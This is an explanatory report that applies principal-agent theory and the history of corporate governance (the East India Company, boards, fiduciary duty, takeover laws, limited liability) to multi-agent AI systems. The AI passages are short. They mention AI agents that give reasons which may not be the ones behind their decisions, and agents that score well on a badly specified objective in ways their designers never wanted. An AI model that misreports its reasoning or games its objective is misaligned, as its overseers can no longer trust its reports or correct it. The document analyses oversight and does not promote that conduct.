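# Governing AI systems that no single controller directs: lessons from principal-agent theory and the corporation

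## What principals, agents and agency costs are

Companies, markets and networks of AI programs all consist of many parts that act on their own information, and the whole may do something that none of the parts chose. Economists and lawyers have long studied how to keep control of one such system, the large company. Its owners depend on managers and employees whom they cannot fully watch and whose goals may differ from theirs. Principal-agent theory, the part of economics that deals with this problem, starts with only two parties and one task.

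The principal is the party whose goals should count, and the agent is whoever acts for the principal. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) defines the relationship as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service for them and delegate some authority to make decisions. This delegation creates the difficulty. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) applies the terms more broadly, to cases without a contract. It treats a careless driver as the agent and the person the driver hits as the principal, and likewise a polluter as the agent and the surrounding society as the principal. Computer scientists also use "agent" for a kind of software, which this report calls an "AI agent" to avoid confusion.

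### What the principal cannot see

Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe. According to Arrow, it causes trouble only if the result also depends partly on something other than what the agent does. A landlord who finds a poor harvest cannot tell whether the tenant was idle or the weather was bad. If the harvest depended on work alone, the landlord could infer from it how much the tenant had worked. Economists also call this problem moral hazard, a term they took from insurance, where a fire policy gives an owner less reason to be careful with matches.

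Hidden information is what the agent knows and the principal does not. The principal may see what the agent does and still not know whether it was the right thing to do. Bengt Holmström, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on contracts, met this problem in his first job, at a Finnish conglomerate with 20 to 30 factories. Headquarters had built a large planning model to distribute investment money, and he had to collect the data for it. Holmström (2016) recalled in *Pay For Performance and Beyond* that the factories wanted to know which numbers to feed into the model so that their own plans would get enough money. He advised the company to drop the project.

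Hidden information also affects whom a principal ends up dealing with, which economists call adverse selection. An insurer that charges everyone the same premium will sell more cover to people who know they are bad risks and less to good risks.

A principal often faces both problems at once and cannot simply add together the remedies for each. Martimort, Poudou and Thomas (2025), in *Optimal Contracts under Moral Hazard, Adverse Selection and Limited Liability*, studied a buyer who knows neither the seller's costs nor effort. They found that the best contract always combines features that would appear in separate contracts if the buyer faced only one of the problems.

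### The three parts of agency cost

Jensen and Meckling divided the cost of delegation into three parts. The principal pays for monitoring, which includes budget limits, operating rules and pay schemes as well as watching the agent. The agent pays for bonding, which is what it spends to guarantee that it will not do certain harmful things, or that the principal will be compensated if it does. The third part, the residual loss, is the money value of the gap between the agent's decisions and those that would have served the principal best, after both sides have done as much monitoring and bonding as is worthwhile.

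Agency cost is the sum of the principal's monitoring costs, the agent's bonding costs and the residual loss. More monitoring usually reduces the residual loss, but past some point the extra checks cost more than the losses they prevent. A principal who wants to minimize the total will therefore tolerate some misconduct or slack, and finding it does not prove that anyone supervised badly.

### A worked example

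A principal hires an agent for a project that will yield either 2,000 or 500. The chance of the higher yield is 2/3 if the agent makes an effort and 1/3 if not. Effort costs the agent 100, in time or trouble, and the principal sees only the result. For simplicity, suppose that the agent could earn nothing elsewhere, that both parties care only about average amounts, and that the agent makes the effort whenever doing so leaves it no worse off. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) uses a goldmine example with the same outputs and odds but a different cost of effort and bonus.

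The project yields 1,500 on average with effort (2/3 × 2,000 + 1/3 × 500) and 1,000 without it. Effort adds 500 and costs 100. A principal who could see the effort would pay 100 for it and nothing otherwise, and would keep 1,400.

Since the principal cannot see it, a flat wage achieves nothing: the agent collects the wage either way and saves itself the 100. The principal may as well pay zero and keep 1,000. The alternative is to pay for the result. Let the agent receive a bonus b after a yield of 2,000 and nothing after 500. It makes the effort if

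(2/3) × b − 100 ≥ (1/3) × b,

that is, if b is at least 300. Effort raises the chance of the bonus by one third, so the bonus has to be three times what the effort costs. The principal pays 300 in two cases out of three, which comes to 200 on average, and keeps 1,300.

That is 100 less than the principal would keep if effort were visible. The agent makes the same effort and the project yields the same 1,500, so nothing is wasted. The 100 goes to the agent, which receives 200 on average for work that costs it 100. Economists call this surplus a rent. The agent earns it because the principal can do no more to penalize a bad result than pay nothing.

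If the principal can impose a fine, the rent disappears. Suppose the agent receives 200 after a good result and pays 100 after a bad one. The gap between the two outcomes is still 300, so the agent still has reason to make the effort, but its average pay is now 2/3 × 200 − 1/3 × 100 = 100, which equals the cost of the effort. The principal keeps 1,400 again. A deposit, which is bonding in Jensen and Meckling's sense, works equally well. The agent hands over 100 at the start, gets it back with another 200 if the project succeeds, and forfeits it otherwise.

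| Arrangement | Agent gets after 2,000 | Agent gets after 500 | Effort? | Principal keeps, on average | Agent keeps, on average, after the cost of any effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 0 | No | 1,000 | 0 |
| Visible effort, wage of 100 | 100 | 100 | Yes | 1,400 | 0 |
| Bonus, no fine | 300 | 0 | Yes | 1,300 | 100 |
| Bonus and fine | 200 | −100 | Yes | 1,400 | 0 |
| Agent leases the project for 1,400 | 600 | −900 | Yes | 1,400 | 0 |

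The last row shows the standard solution. The agent pays a fixed price and keeps whatever the project yields, so it has a full incentive to work and the principal doesn't need to monitor it. But the agent must be able to afford a loss of 900. Arrow pointed out that this solution fails when the risks are large compared with the agent's wealth, and remarked that the president of a large corporation can hardly be held responsible for the swings in its income. Even an agent that can afford the loss may dislike the risk, and will then want extra pay for bearing it. *Moral Hazard*, a University of Oslo text, accordingly identifies two forms of the cost of inducing hidden effort: the cost of putting risk on the agent, and rents.

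A rent transfers money from the principal to the agent, but it can also prevent worthwhile work. Suppose the good result is worth 950 instead of 2,000. Effort now adds 150 on average and still costs 100, so it is still worth making. But the principal would have to pay 200 on average to get that 150. It therefore offers no bonus, the agent makes no effort, and together they lose a gain of 50.

Monitoring is the other way to reduce the rent. Suppose that an inspection catches an idle agent half the time and never accuses a diligent one, and that an agent caught idling gets no bonus. An idle agent now has only a 1/6 chance of earning the bonus, so a bonus of 200 is enough, and the principal's average payment falls from 200 to about 133. The inspection is worth buying at any price up to about 67. Holmström's informativeness principle gives the general rule that an extra signal is valuable if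 and only if it provides information about what the agent did beyond what the result already provides. In his example of burglary insurance, if precautions affect whether a break-in happens but not how much the burglar takes, the customer should pay a fixed deductible and the insurer should pay the rest, whatever the size of the loss.

These calculations assume that the principal measures the result correctly, which in practice is often the weakest assumption. If a good result pays the agent 300 more than a bad one, the agent gains by passing off a bad result as good whenever doing so costs less than 300. Holmström cites the American bank Wells Fargo, where strong monetary incentives led some managers to sell phony accounts to increase their bonuses. After 25 years of work on incentives, he concluded that firms are usually better off avoiding strong financial incentives inside the organisation,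 and sometimes better off without any pay for performance.

Arrow had already noticed that real contracts rarely resemble those in the models. For example, a doctor's fee does not depend on whether the patient recovers, even though patients cannot judge the doctor's diligence. Professional ethics and reputation do much to keep doctors diligent, but the models of his time, in which rewards were almost entirely money, did not account for them.

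### AI agents, orchestrators and sub-agents

An AI agent is a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, that plans and uses tools to act over many steps. For example, a chatbot can describe the flights to Lisbon, while an AI agent with a browser and a payment card can compare the fares and book a seat.

Developers often divide a large job among several AI agents. One agent, the orchestrator, splits the job into parts, assigns them to other agents, called sub-agents, and combines their results. According to Rauba and colleagues, each sub-agent works from its own instructions and whatever it finds along the way, while the orchestrator sees only what the sub-agents hand in, which it merges into a single result, for instance by a vote. If twenty sub-agents each read fifty court judgments and return a paragraph, the orchestrator summarizes all thousand judgments from those twenty paragraphs,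 without having read any of the judgments itself.

The orchestrator is then a principal whose sub-agents have information it lacks. One reason is that a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Another is that delegating would save little if the orchestrator read everything its sub-agents read. Rauba and colleagues add that a model's internal calculations are very hard to interpret, and that the reasons a model gives for a decision may not be the ones that produced it. For a human supervisor, checking the work can also take longer than doing it.

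Hidden information does no harm as long as both sides pursue the same goal and the agent reports what matters. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind write in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda. An agent can still pursue something other than what its principal wants when designers specify an objective badly and the system scores well on it in a way they never wanted.

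### One principal or many

How much of this applies to a large system depends on the number of agents and, even more, on the number of principals. With one agent and one principal, as in the worked example, the principal writes the rules and bears the consequences of writing them badly. A person who asks one AI agent to book a flight is in this position.

When one principal has many agents, it still sets the rules for all of them, as when a company runs an orchestrator and twenty sub-agents. Having many agents can even help, because the principal can compare those that face the same conditions. If nineteen tenant farmers had a good harvest, the weather does not explain why the twentieth had a bad one. Holmström warns that such comparisons may discourage agents from cooperating, or encourage them to collude. The principal also needs to see each agent's results separately, because if it sees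 only the joint output, each agent can leave the work to the others.

Layers complicate delegation further, since a party in the middle is an agent to those above it and a principal to those below. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes a client who hires a wealth manager, who in turn uses an AI system. If the manager leaves a fact out of the client's file, the AI system will not have it unless someone asks for it or supplies it later, so the system can follow its instructions exactly and still serve the client badly. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) proposes that an AI agent may not delegate more authority than it received.

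When there are many agents and many principals, nobody sets the rules for all of them. A traveller's AI agent may bargain with a hotel's agent and an airline's agent, and each of the three principals can instruct, check and correct only its own. Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to act increasingly for different people and organisations, with objectives that the other parties do not know. Principals who share an agent may each leave the others to monitor it, or repeat checks that another has already made. Rival principals also affect one another's contracts. In Arrow's example of competing insurers, the customers each company attracts depend on what the others offer, and there may be no set of offers that all the companies would be willing to keep.

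An aggregate system has many interacting components, and no single party decides its overall behaviour. Jensen and Meckling thought an ordinary company came close to this. They described the firm as a legal fiction at the centre of many contracts with owners, workers, suppliers and customers. They compared its behaviour to that of a market, where the outcome comes from a process that balances conflicting aims. They observed that people often make the mistake of speaking of organisations as if they were persons with intentions, but seldom speak of the wheat market that way. They also noted that statutes and courts limit which contracts people can write and enforce, so a new law or court decision can change how an organisation works even when nobody inside it chose the change.

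## How shareholders control companies they do not run

The East India Company depended on agents it could hardly observe. The English Crown chartered it in 1600 with a monopoly of English trade beyond the Cape of Good Hope, and by 1657 it had permanent capital, regular shareholders' meetings and a large administration. Its ship captains and its factors, the merchants who ran its warehouses in Asia, often worked 6,000 miles from London. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, put the voyage at six to eight months, so years could pass before the directors punished anyone. The directors got most of their news about Asian markets from the employees whose results they wanted to judge, so if a ship came home late with a poor cargo, they could not easily tell bad luck from self-dealing.

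Many employees traded on their own account. Factors "borrowed" Company money for private ventures, and officers smuggled goods into England beyond the cargo space the Company allowed them. Captains also carried goods from one Asian port to another for their own profit, in ships the Company was paying for, instead of loading at a warehouse and sailing home. Erikson and Bearman think this third practice affected the pattern of trade far more than the other two.

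### Bonds, dismissal and permitted private trade

The Company first tried oaths and bonds. Edward Barlow, first mate of the *Delight* in 1682, wrote that the Company made its men swear not to deal in the goods it traded in, and then demanded a bond of 500 pounds or more from each. On how people had kept the oath, he wrote, "let their own consciences be the judge". He later became a captain and a private trader. Erikson and Bearman report that oaths and bonds failed to make employees on short-term contracts comply. A bond works like the deposit in the worked example, but the principal in that example could see whether the project had succeeded, while the Company had to discover a breach from half a world away before it could keep anyone's money.

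The Company also dismissed and fined captains it caught trading privately, Erikson told Columbia Magazine. She said the practice had begun by 1620. But the Company later leased its ships from owners who sold the captaincies, and the buyers could resell them or leave them to their heirs. The Company therefore could not choose its own captains, a case of adverse selection, and it did not fully reform the system until the 1780s.

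The third method was to permit some private trade. The Company's minutes for 1668, printed in *A Calendar of the Court Minutes*, record that it allowed several named men to ship private goods on particular vessels. Such permission was partly a substitute for wages. Pay was low, and 15% to 20% of the men died in each sailing season. The Company's own agents also persuaded it to free private trade, according to *The Changing Place of Fraud in Seventeenth-century Public Debates*.

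The allowance also gave captains a reason to stay in Asia. Officers and seamen could fill a sizable part of the hold with their own goods when sailing between Asian ports, so a captain earned more the longer he stayed. Ships then missed the season for rounding the Cape, and the Company owed the shipowners a charge for each delayed voyage. These charges probably came to as much as 36% of total profits within sailing seasons. The directors offered captains gratuities for returning on time and filled their letters with demands for "quick despatch", without much success.

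Putting a supervisor closer to the agents did not reliably help either. William Monson, whose business papers Mentz studied, was both a high-ranking Company servant and a leading private merchant in Madras. The rival Dutch company banned its employees from trading within Asia and tried to control them from a headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta. According to Erikson and Bearman, the officials there siphoned off profits and concentrated on existing sources of income, and the company failed to pursue direct trade with China.

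The English directors' tools mostly failed to achieve what the directors wanted, but the Company may have benefited from that failure. Erikson and Bearman reconstructed the routes of 4,572 English voyages between 1601 and 1833. The number of active ports rose sharply in 1680 and stayed high until the mid-eighteenth century, when private trade flourished. The *Princess Amelia*, which sailed in the 1720 season, called at Mokha in Arabia, Bombay, Batavia and two Chinese ports, among others, linking markets that other ships served separately. Erikson and Bearman argue that such voyages created a dense trading network that benefited the Company in the long run, though no captain or director had planned it. Their data record where ships went but not what anyone earned, so the evidence that the network existed is stronger than the evidence that the Company gained from it.

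Captains' private trade declined after about 1760. The Company's conquests in India had given it the resources to enforce its rules, and competitors were making the trade less profitable. Both changes reduced what a captain could expect to gain by disobeying, which the oaths had not done.

### Other people's money

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith argued that the joint-stock company, in which many people buy transferable shares in a business that directors run, would always suffer some negligence and waste because of its form. Most shareholders, he wrote, seldom pretend to understand the business and contentedly take whatever dividend the directors give them. They can be passive because they risk only a limited sum. The directors are "managers rather of other people's money than of their own", and Smith did not expect them to watch over it as partners watch over theirs. He added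 that such companies had seldom succeeded in foreign trade without a monopoly.

Readers disagree about how much of this Smith meant for companies in general. *On Smith's Approach to Corporate Governance* (2009), on the blog Adam Smith's Lost Legacy, argues that distance from supervision magnified the managers' faults, since the voyage to India and back took more than a year. Smith wrote that he meant to censure the Company's system of government and the situation of its servants, not their character. His remedy, as Donoghue explains in *Adam Smith on the Wretched Spirit of Monopoly*, was to abolish the Company's monopoly and have Parliament supervise its rule in India more tightly.

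By the twentieth century the joint-stock company dominated American industry. In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), Adolf Berle, a lawyer, and Gardiner Means, an economist, examined who controlled the 200 largest American non-financial companies at the start of 1930. They sorted the companies by who could in practice choose the board of directors. They classified a company as controlled by its management if no shareholder had a large enough block of shares to choose the board, which usually took about 20%.

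| Who had ultimate control | Share of the 200 companies | Share of their assets |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 44% | 58% |
| Owners of a large minority of the shares | 23% | 14% |
| Owners using a legal device, such as non-voting shares | 21% | 22% |
| Owners of a majority of the shares | 5% | 2% |
| Owners of nearly all the shares | 6% | 4% |
| A court-appointed receiver | 1% | Almost none |

These figures made the separation of ownership and control a standard topic in law and economics, but they were partly guesswork. The sociologist Maurice Zeitlin pointed out in 1974 that Berle and Means had enough information to place only 22% of the 200 companies definitely under management control. They classed the others in that group as management-controlled because they found no dominant owner, but such an owner might have held shares through relatives, trusts or other companies. George Stigler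 and Claire Friedland objected in 1983 that the classification did not establish any harm, since data from the period did not show that management-controlled companies earned less. But few top managers own much of their companies even now. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) cites a representative sample of large American companies in which 90% of chief executives owned less than 5% of their company.

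### What a small stake does to a manager

A manager who owns 10% of a company pays 10 cents of each company dollar he spends on himself, and the other shareholders pay 90. Jensen and Meckling worked this out for a founder who sells part of his business and stays on to run it. Their example is a founder who keeps 95%, but the same reasoning applies to any share.

Suppose the founder of a business would like a grander office. It would cost the business $100,000, add nothing to profits, and be worth $30,000 to him. If he is the sole owner, he will not buy it. If he has sold 90% of the shares, his share of the cost is only $10,000, so he will buy it. He gains $20,000, the other shareholders lose $90,000, and together they are $70,000 worse off.

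If the buyers of the shares expect the founder to buy the office, he bears the whole loss himself. They will value the company at 900,000 and pay 810,000 for their 90%. He then has 810,000 in cash, shares worth 90,000 and an office worth 30,000 to him, a total of 930,000 instead of the 1,000,000 he had before. Since he loses 70,000, he would gladly pay a smaller sum for a guarantee that he will not buy the office. Jensen and Meckling used this reasoning to explain why managers hire independent auditors and publish accounts even when nobody forces them to.

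The argument holds only if buyers forecast the manager's behaviour correctly, at least on average. Shareholders are also unprotected if they bought before an unexpected change, such as a new law that makes the manager harder to remove.

Jensen and Meckling used offices and other perquisites as their example because these are easy to analyse. They thought the more important conflict was probably over effort. A manager with a small stake has less reason to take on the trouble and anxiety of looking for profitable new ventures or learning about new technologies. Shareholders have more difficulty detecting this, because the accounts show spending on an expensive carpet but not a factory that nobody proposed.

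### Separating proposal from approval

Large companies with scattered owners have survived competition from firms whose owners run them, which is surprising if small stakes cause such losses. Fama and Jensen (1983) set out to explain this in *Separation of Ownership and Control*. They divided a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and measuring how well it went so that those responsible can be rewarded or penalized. Their rule is that where the people running an organisation do not bear most of the financial consequences, those who propose and carry out a decision should not also approve it and check the result.

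In a company considering a new factory, for instance, the head of a division may propose and build it, while the board approves the money and later compares the costs with the plan. For other decisions, the division head takes the board's role, approving and checking what the plant managers below propose. The rule also applies to clerks. Auditors recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not receive or record the customers' payments.

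Having one person propose a decision and another approve it takes time, and the approver usually knows less than the proposer. A small business can avoid this if one or two people have all the relevant knowledge and, together with their relatives and close associates, own most of the business. They can then make and check the decisions themselves. But the owners must put much of their wealth into one firm, and the firm has to choose its managers partly for their money and their willingness to risk it. A large company can choose managers for their skill and spread the risk over thousands of shareholders.

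Fama and Jensen supported the rule by pointing out that large law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers, charities and universities separate the steps in much the same way. They reasoned that organisations that control their agency problems cheaply outlast those that do not. This evidence is suggestive, but organisations can survive for other reasons. A monopoly helped the East India Company trade for more than two centuries, though for much of that time it could not control its captains. Fama and Jensen also expected that a chief executive who seems to dominate a company has more often worked well with its controls than suppressed them, though an outsider would have difficulty telling which.

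### Boards, audits and disclosure

The board of directors, which shareholders elect, is at the top of this system. Shareholders also usually keep a vote on mergers, new share issues and the choice of auditor. The board hires, pays and dismisses the top managers and approves their main plans. Some of its members are usually managers of the company, because they know the most about it. The others come from outside, and they settle disputes among the managers and handle matters in which managers have an obvious personal interest, such as their pay.

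But outside directors are agents too, and they often own few shares. According to Fama and Jensen, they monitor managers to protect their reputations. Most of them are managers elsewhere, and a company that fails under their supervision lowers their value to other employers. This incentive works only if other employers can tell a careful director from an agreeable one and prefer the careful one. They may not, because managers nominate the outside directors when a company is doing well.

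A board needs information from people other than the chief executive. Colleagues learn a great deal about one another at work, and Fama and Jensen expected boards to use this knowledge by hearing from several top managers and some managers below them. Only the board should be able to dismiss senior managers, so that they can speak without fear of reprisal from one another. People report on colleagues when they want promotion and believe that the board judges fairly. The method fails when they gain more by covering for each other. The East India Company's ship officers carried home the factors' reports on the market, and Erikson and Bearman suspect that long periods at close quarters made it easier for the officers to collude.

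Auditors check whether the accounts match the underlying records. In many companies a committee of outside directors oversees the auditors and also hears from the internal auditors and the finance staff, so the board does not rely only on the managers who produced the figures. An audit works best on things that leave a trace, such as payments, inventory and contracts. It works only if the people who keep the records and the people who handle the money will not easily collude to falsify the records, and if the auditor would rather lose a client than approve false accounts.

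Disclosure helps people outside the company monitor its managers. Since the 1930s American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to publish financial information regularly. Few shareholders read the accounts closely, but those who do will buy or sell, and the share price then reflects their opinion, so even the passive shareholders Smith described can learn from it. But disclosure restrains managers only if they care about the price, for example because they own shares or fear that a low price will attract someone who wants to replace them.

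### Duties that courts enforce

No contract can list everything a manager must not do, so the law imposes fiduciary duties, which are general obligations on people who manage other people's affairs. Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, imposes two such duties on directors and senior officers. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interests before their own. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors breach these duties.

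Courts enforce the duty of loyalty much more strictly than the duty of care. Judges generally do not second-guess a business decision that directors made honestly and on reasonable information, even if it turned out badly, because directors who had to pay for every failed venture would avoid risk. Delaware also lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. A director who sells his own land to the company at an inflated price therefore faces much more legal risk than one who has the company overpay for a stranger's land. Both duties depend on an identifiable person who can understand a broadly worded obligation, whose motives a court can infer from documents and testimony, and who fears a judgment or public disgrace.

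Directors' duties extend to harm that none of them ordered or knew about. Caremark, an American health-care company, paid about 250 million dollars in fines and reimbursements after investigations into payments its employees had made to doctors who referred patients to it. Its shareholders sued the directors. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen of the Delaware Court of Chancery approved a settlement that cost the directors nothing, but he wrote in his opinion that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for informing senior managers and the board of important matters, including breaches of the law.

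The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). It held that directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they set them up and then consciously failed to monitor them. Either way, shareholders must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Allen had called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win, and for two decades courts dismissed most such claims early.

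A claim got further in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas company that made only ice cream. In 2015, listeria bacteria in its products killed three people. The shareholder who sued alleged that tests and inspections had been finding contamination and other faults for years, and that management had not passed the warnings on to the board. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee, no rule requiring management to report on food safety and no regular time for discussing it. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case go ahead. It accepted that managers ran the plants under food-safety regulations, but held that this did not excuse the board from trying to oversee the company's most important risk.

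This duty requires directors to arrange for someone to look for harms and report them to the board, but not to foresee or prevent every harm. That suits large organisations, where the relevant facts are often available at lower levels long before anyone at the top hears of them. The duty depends on employees recognising warnings and passing them on, and on directors acting once they can no longer claim ignorance. A board that wants only to avoid liability might set up a committee and then learn little from it.

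### Pay in shares

Giving managers shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price, makes them bear more of the cost of waste. If a manager's stake rises from 1% to 5%, a wasted dollar costs him five cents instead of one, though the other shareholders still lose 95 cents. Few managers could afford to buy a much larger part of a big company, and giving it to them would cost the other shareholders a great deal.

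Paying managers in shares works only if they want money more than anything else they could take from the company, including an easy life. The share price must also follow the real value of the business rather than the managers' account of it. If managers can raise the price by hiding a loss, they gain from hiding it, like the Wells Fargo managers who sold phony accounts to earn bonuses.

Someone also has to stop managers from setting their own pay. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that the average pay of chief executives rose after state laws made their companies harder to take over. Pay rose more in companies where no large shareholder sat on the board. This suggests that a director with a large stake in the company bargains harder over pay than one who has only a reputation to protect.

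### Takeovers, and a test of what they do

When the board is the problem, shareholders can sell to someone who will replace it. In a hostile takeover, a bidder offers to buy shares directly from the shareholders over the managers' objections. A dissident can also ask the shareholders to vote in new directors. Fama and Jensen called the takeover market a court of last resort, and thought it allowed boards to rely heavily on insiders. The threat of a takeover works only if managers value their jobs and an outsider can recognise bad management from published information and raise the money for a bid.

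Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states made hostile takeovers harder by passing "business combination" laws, which let Bertrand and Mullainathan measure the effect of the takeover threat. If a bidder acquired a large block of shares without the board's prior approval, the laws barred it for three to five years from merging with the company or buying the company's assets. Since bidders often sold some of the assets to repay the loans that financed the purchase, the laws nearly gave management a veto.

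Each of these laws applied to companies incorporated in the state that passed it, wherever their factories were. A New York factory owned by a company incorporated in Delaware came under Delaware's 1988 law, while a nearby factory owned by a company incorporated in California did not. Bertrand and Mullainathan compared changes in such factories, which faced the same local economy, to avoid confusing the effects of a law with those of a local boom or recession. They used census records on American manufacturing from 1976 to 1995, with 224,188 observations, each covering one factory in one year.

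After a law passed, wages in the protected companies rose relative to those in the others, by about 1% for production workers and about 4% for white-collar workers. Production wages did not differ significantly in the year before a law, but were about 1.5% higher one year after it and 1.9% higher from the second year on, as one would expect if the laws caused the rise. The protected companies closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, so their overall size did not change significantly. Their productivity fell, and their return on capital fell by nearly 1%.

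These managers seem to have wanted a quiet life, with contented employees and fewer hard decisions about opening and closing factories. That fits Jensen and Meckling's suspicion that lost effort matters more than perquisites. Many economists had assumed instead that managers left to themselves would build empires. Workers gained from the higher wages, but productivity also fell, so the laws did more than move money from shareholders to employees.

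These estimates depend on the assumption that the laws changed the threat of takeover. Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, doubt that they did so in the way this method requires. Thirty-eight states had passed earlier strong anti-takeover laws, which remained in force until a Supreme Court decision in 1982, so many companies already had strong protection during part of the period treated as before the later laws. Many also had defences of their own, such as the poison pill, a plan to issue cheap new shares to everyone except a hostile bidder. Karpoff and Wittry reran tests from other studies of the same laws, covering seven measures of company behaviour. When they controlled for these complications, the effect of the laws became statistically insignificant for four of the seven measures. Among companies with their own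 defences, it was insignificant for all seven. They did not repeat the tests on plants and wages, so Bertrand and Mullainathan's results remain plausible evidence that the threat of takeover restrains managers, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

The origin of the anti-takeover laws also makes the results harder to interpret. For five of the seven measures, Karpoff and Wittry found the main effect in companies that had lobbied for the laws. The insurer Aetna promoted Connecticut's bill, and people called Arizona's law the "Greyhound Bill" because executives of the Greyhound company had all but written it. The threat of takeover stops restraining managers if they can persuade a legislature to remove it.

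## Limited liability and organisations run by code

A company's shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares, even if the company owes far more than it owns. In Adam Smith's time most English businesses were partnerships, and if a partnership could not pay its debts, creditors could take the partners' houses and savings.

In 1855 Parliament offered limited liability to English companies with at least 25 shareholders, and a year later it lowered the minimum to seven. Supporters argued that large undertakings needed the savings of people who would never stake everything they owned on a business they did not run. They also thought the change fair to creditors, because lenders could see from the word "Limited" in a company's name that its shareholders' liability was capped. Shareholders in companies without this protection could still be ruined. After the City of Glasgow Bank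 failed in 1878, its liquidators demanded £2,750 for every £100 of stock, and most of the shareholders became insolvent.

Limited liability lets people own small parts of many companies. An investor can put 1,000 dollars into each of fifty companies, and if one causes a disaster, she loses only 1,000 dollars. With unlimited liability, each new shareholding would be another risk to all her wealth, so she would do better to own shares in a few companies and watch them closely. She would also have to monitor the other shareholders, since creditors could make her pay whatever the poorer ones could not. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) lists lower monitoring costs and wider diversification among the benefits earlier economists identified.

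The risk that shareholders escape falls on other people. A bank that lends to a limited company can charge more interest, take collateral or ask the owners for a personal guarantee. A neighbour whose well the company poisons never agreed to deal with it, so had no chance to bargain for such protection.

### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* how this weakens the incentive to prevent harm. Suppose a chemical firm has a 1% chance each year of an explosion that would do 10 million dollars of damage to its neighbours. Better valves would remove the danger for 50,000 dollars a year. The expected damage is 100,000 dollars a year (1% × 10 million), so the valves are worth buying.

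But the firm has only 2 million in assets, and a court cannot make it pay more than that. It expects to pay 20,000 a year (1% × 2 million), so it does not spend 50,000 on valves. The firm would need assets of 5 million before the valves paid for themselves.

The firm may also stay in a business that it ought to leave. If the plant earns 30,000 a year before the cost of accidents or valves, it is not worth running, because the valves cost more than it earns and the expected damage without them is 100,000 a year. The owners bear only 20,000 of that damage, so they still make 10,000 a year on average. They also have little reason to buy insurance. Full cover would cost at least 100,000 a year, and 80,000 of that would pay for damage that the neighbours would otherwise bear.

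How much care a firm takes depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take proper care. Suppose the valves only reduce the risk from 1% to 0.4%, and the firm has 6 million in assets. Under strict liability the valves save it 36,000 a year, which is less than they cost. Under a negligence rule they free it from liability and save it 60,000, so it buys them. Shavell concluded that judgment-proof firms take too little care under both rules, but that the problem is less severe under negligence.

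### Remedies and their drawbacks

Lawmakers have several ways to change the decision of the firm that has 2 million. The figures below are again for the case where the valves remove all the risk.

| Rule | What the valves save, on average, each year | Does the firm buy them for 50,000? |
|---|---|---|
| No special rule | 20,000 | No |
| The firm must hold 6 million in assets | 60,000 | Yes, if it can raise the money |
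| The firm must insure for 10 million, and the insurer checks the valves | 100,000 | Yes |
| The firm must insure for 10 million, and the insurer cannot check | 0 | No |
| A wealthy parent company must pay what the firm cannot | 100,000, for firm and parent together | Yes, if the parent can insist on it |
| A regulator requires the valves | 20,000, plus any penalty avoided | Yes, if inspectors enforce the rule |

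Minimum capital requirements keep out some firms that would do more good than harm. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) gives the example of a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage, but whose expected damage is only about $100,000 because accidents are rare. An owner who can pay $100,000 should be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2 million in assets would exclude anyone with less. Shavell found that the best asset requirement is therefore always lower than the harm a firm could do. Some firms can also move assets out of their creditors' reach.

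Compulsory insurance works well if the insurer can see what the firm does and charge accordingly. An insurer can easily check whether a firm has installed a valve, but not how well the firm trains the valve's operators. If the premium is the same regardless, a fully insured firm has no financial reason to take care, whereas an uninsured one stood to lose its 2 million. This is the hidden action problem again, with the insurer as principal. Some people also cannot afford the premium, even for an activity whose benefits exceed the expected harm.

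Holding a firm's parent company or lenders liable brings in parties with more to lose, and it reduces risk to the extent that they can control the firm. A bank that cannot see how carefully its borrower works will charge more for the loan, which leaves the borrower with less to lose. Shavell also cites research suggesting that potential defendants may keep their capital low to limit what a court could take.

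Regulation in advance does not depend on the firm's wealth, but the regulator has to know which precautions are worth requiring. A firm that complies doesn't pay for the accidents that still happen, so too many firms may enter the business. Criminal penalties can deter people who have no money to lose, though prisons are expensive. Since every remedy has a weakness, Shavell thought a combination would probably work best.

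### When parent companies became safer from lawsuits

Akey and Appel used a 1998 US Supreme Court decision to measure how firms respond to such incentives. Under the federal Superfund law of 1980, the owners and operators of a toxic site must pay to clean it up, even if the site has closed. The average clean-up costs $43 million. Many companies own their plants through subsidiaries, which are separate companies with their own limited liability and may go bankrupt before they have paid.

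Federal courts had disagreed about when the parent must pay instead. Some held the parent liable as an operator if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. Others followed ordinary company law, under which a parent is liable only if it has abused the corporate form, for example to commit fraud. The Supreme Court rejected the broader tests in *United States v. Bestfoods*. It held that, without such abuse, a parent was liable only if it had operated the polluting plant itself. Appointing the subsidiary's directors and approving its budgets was not enough.

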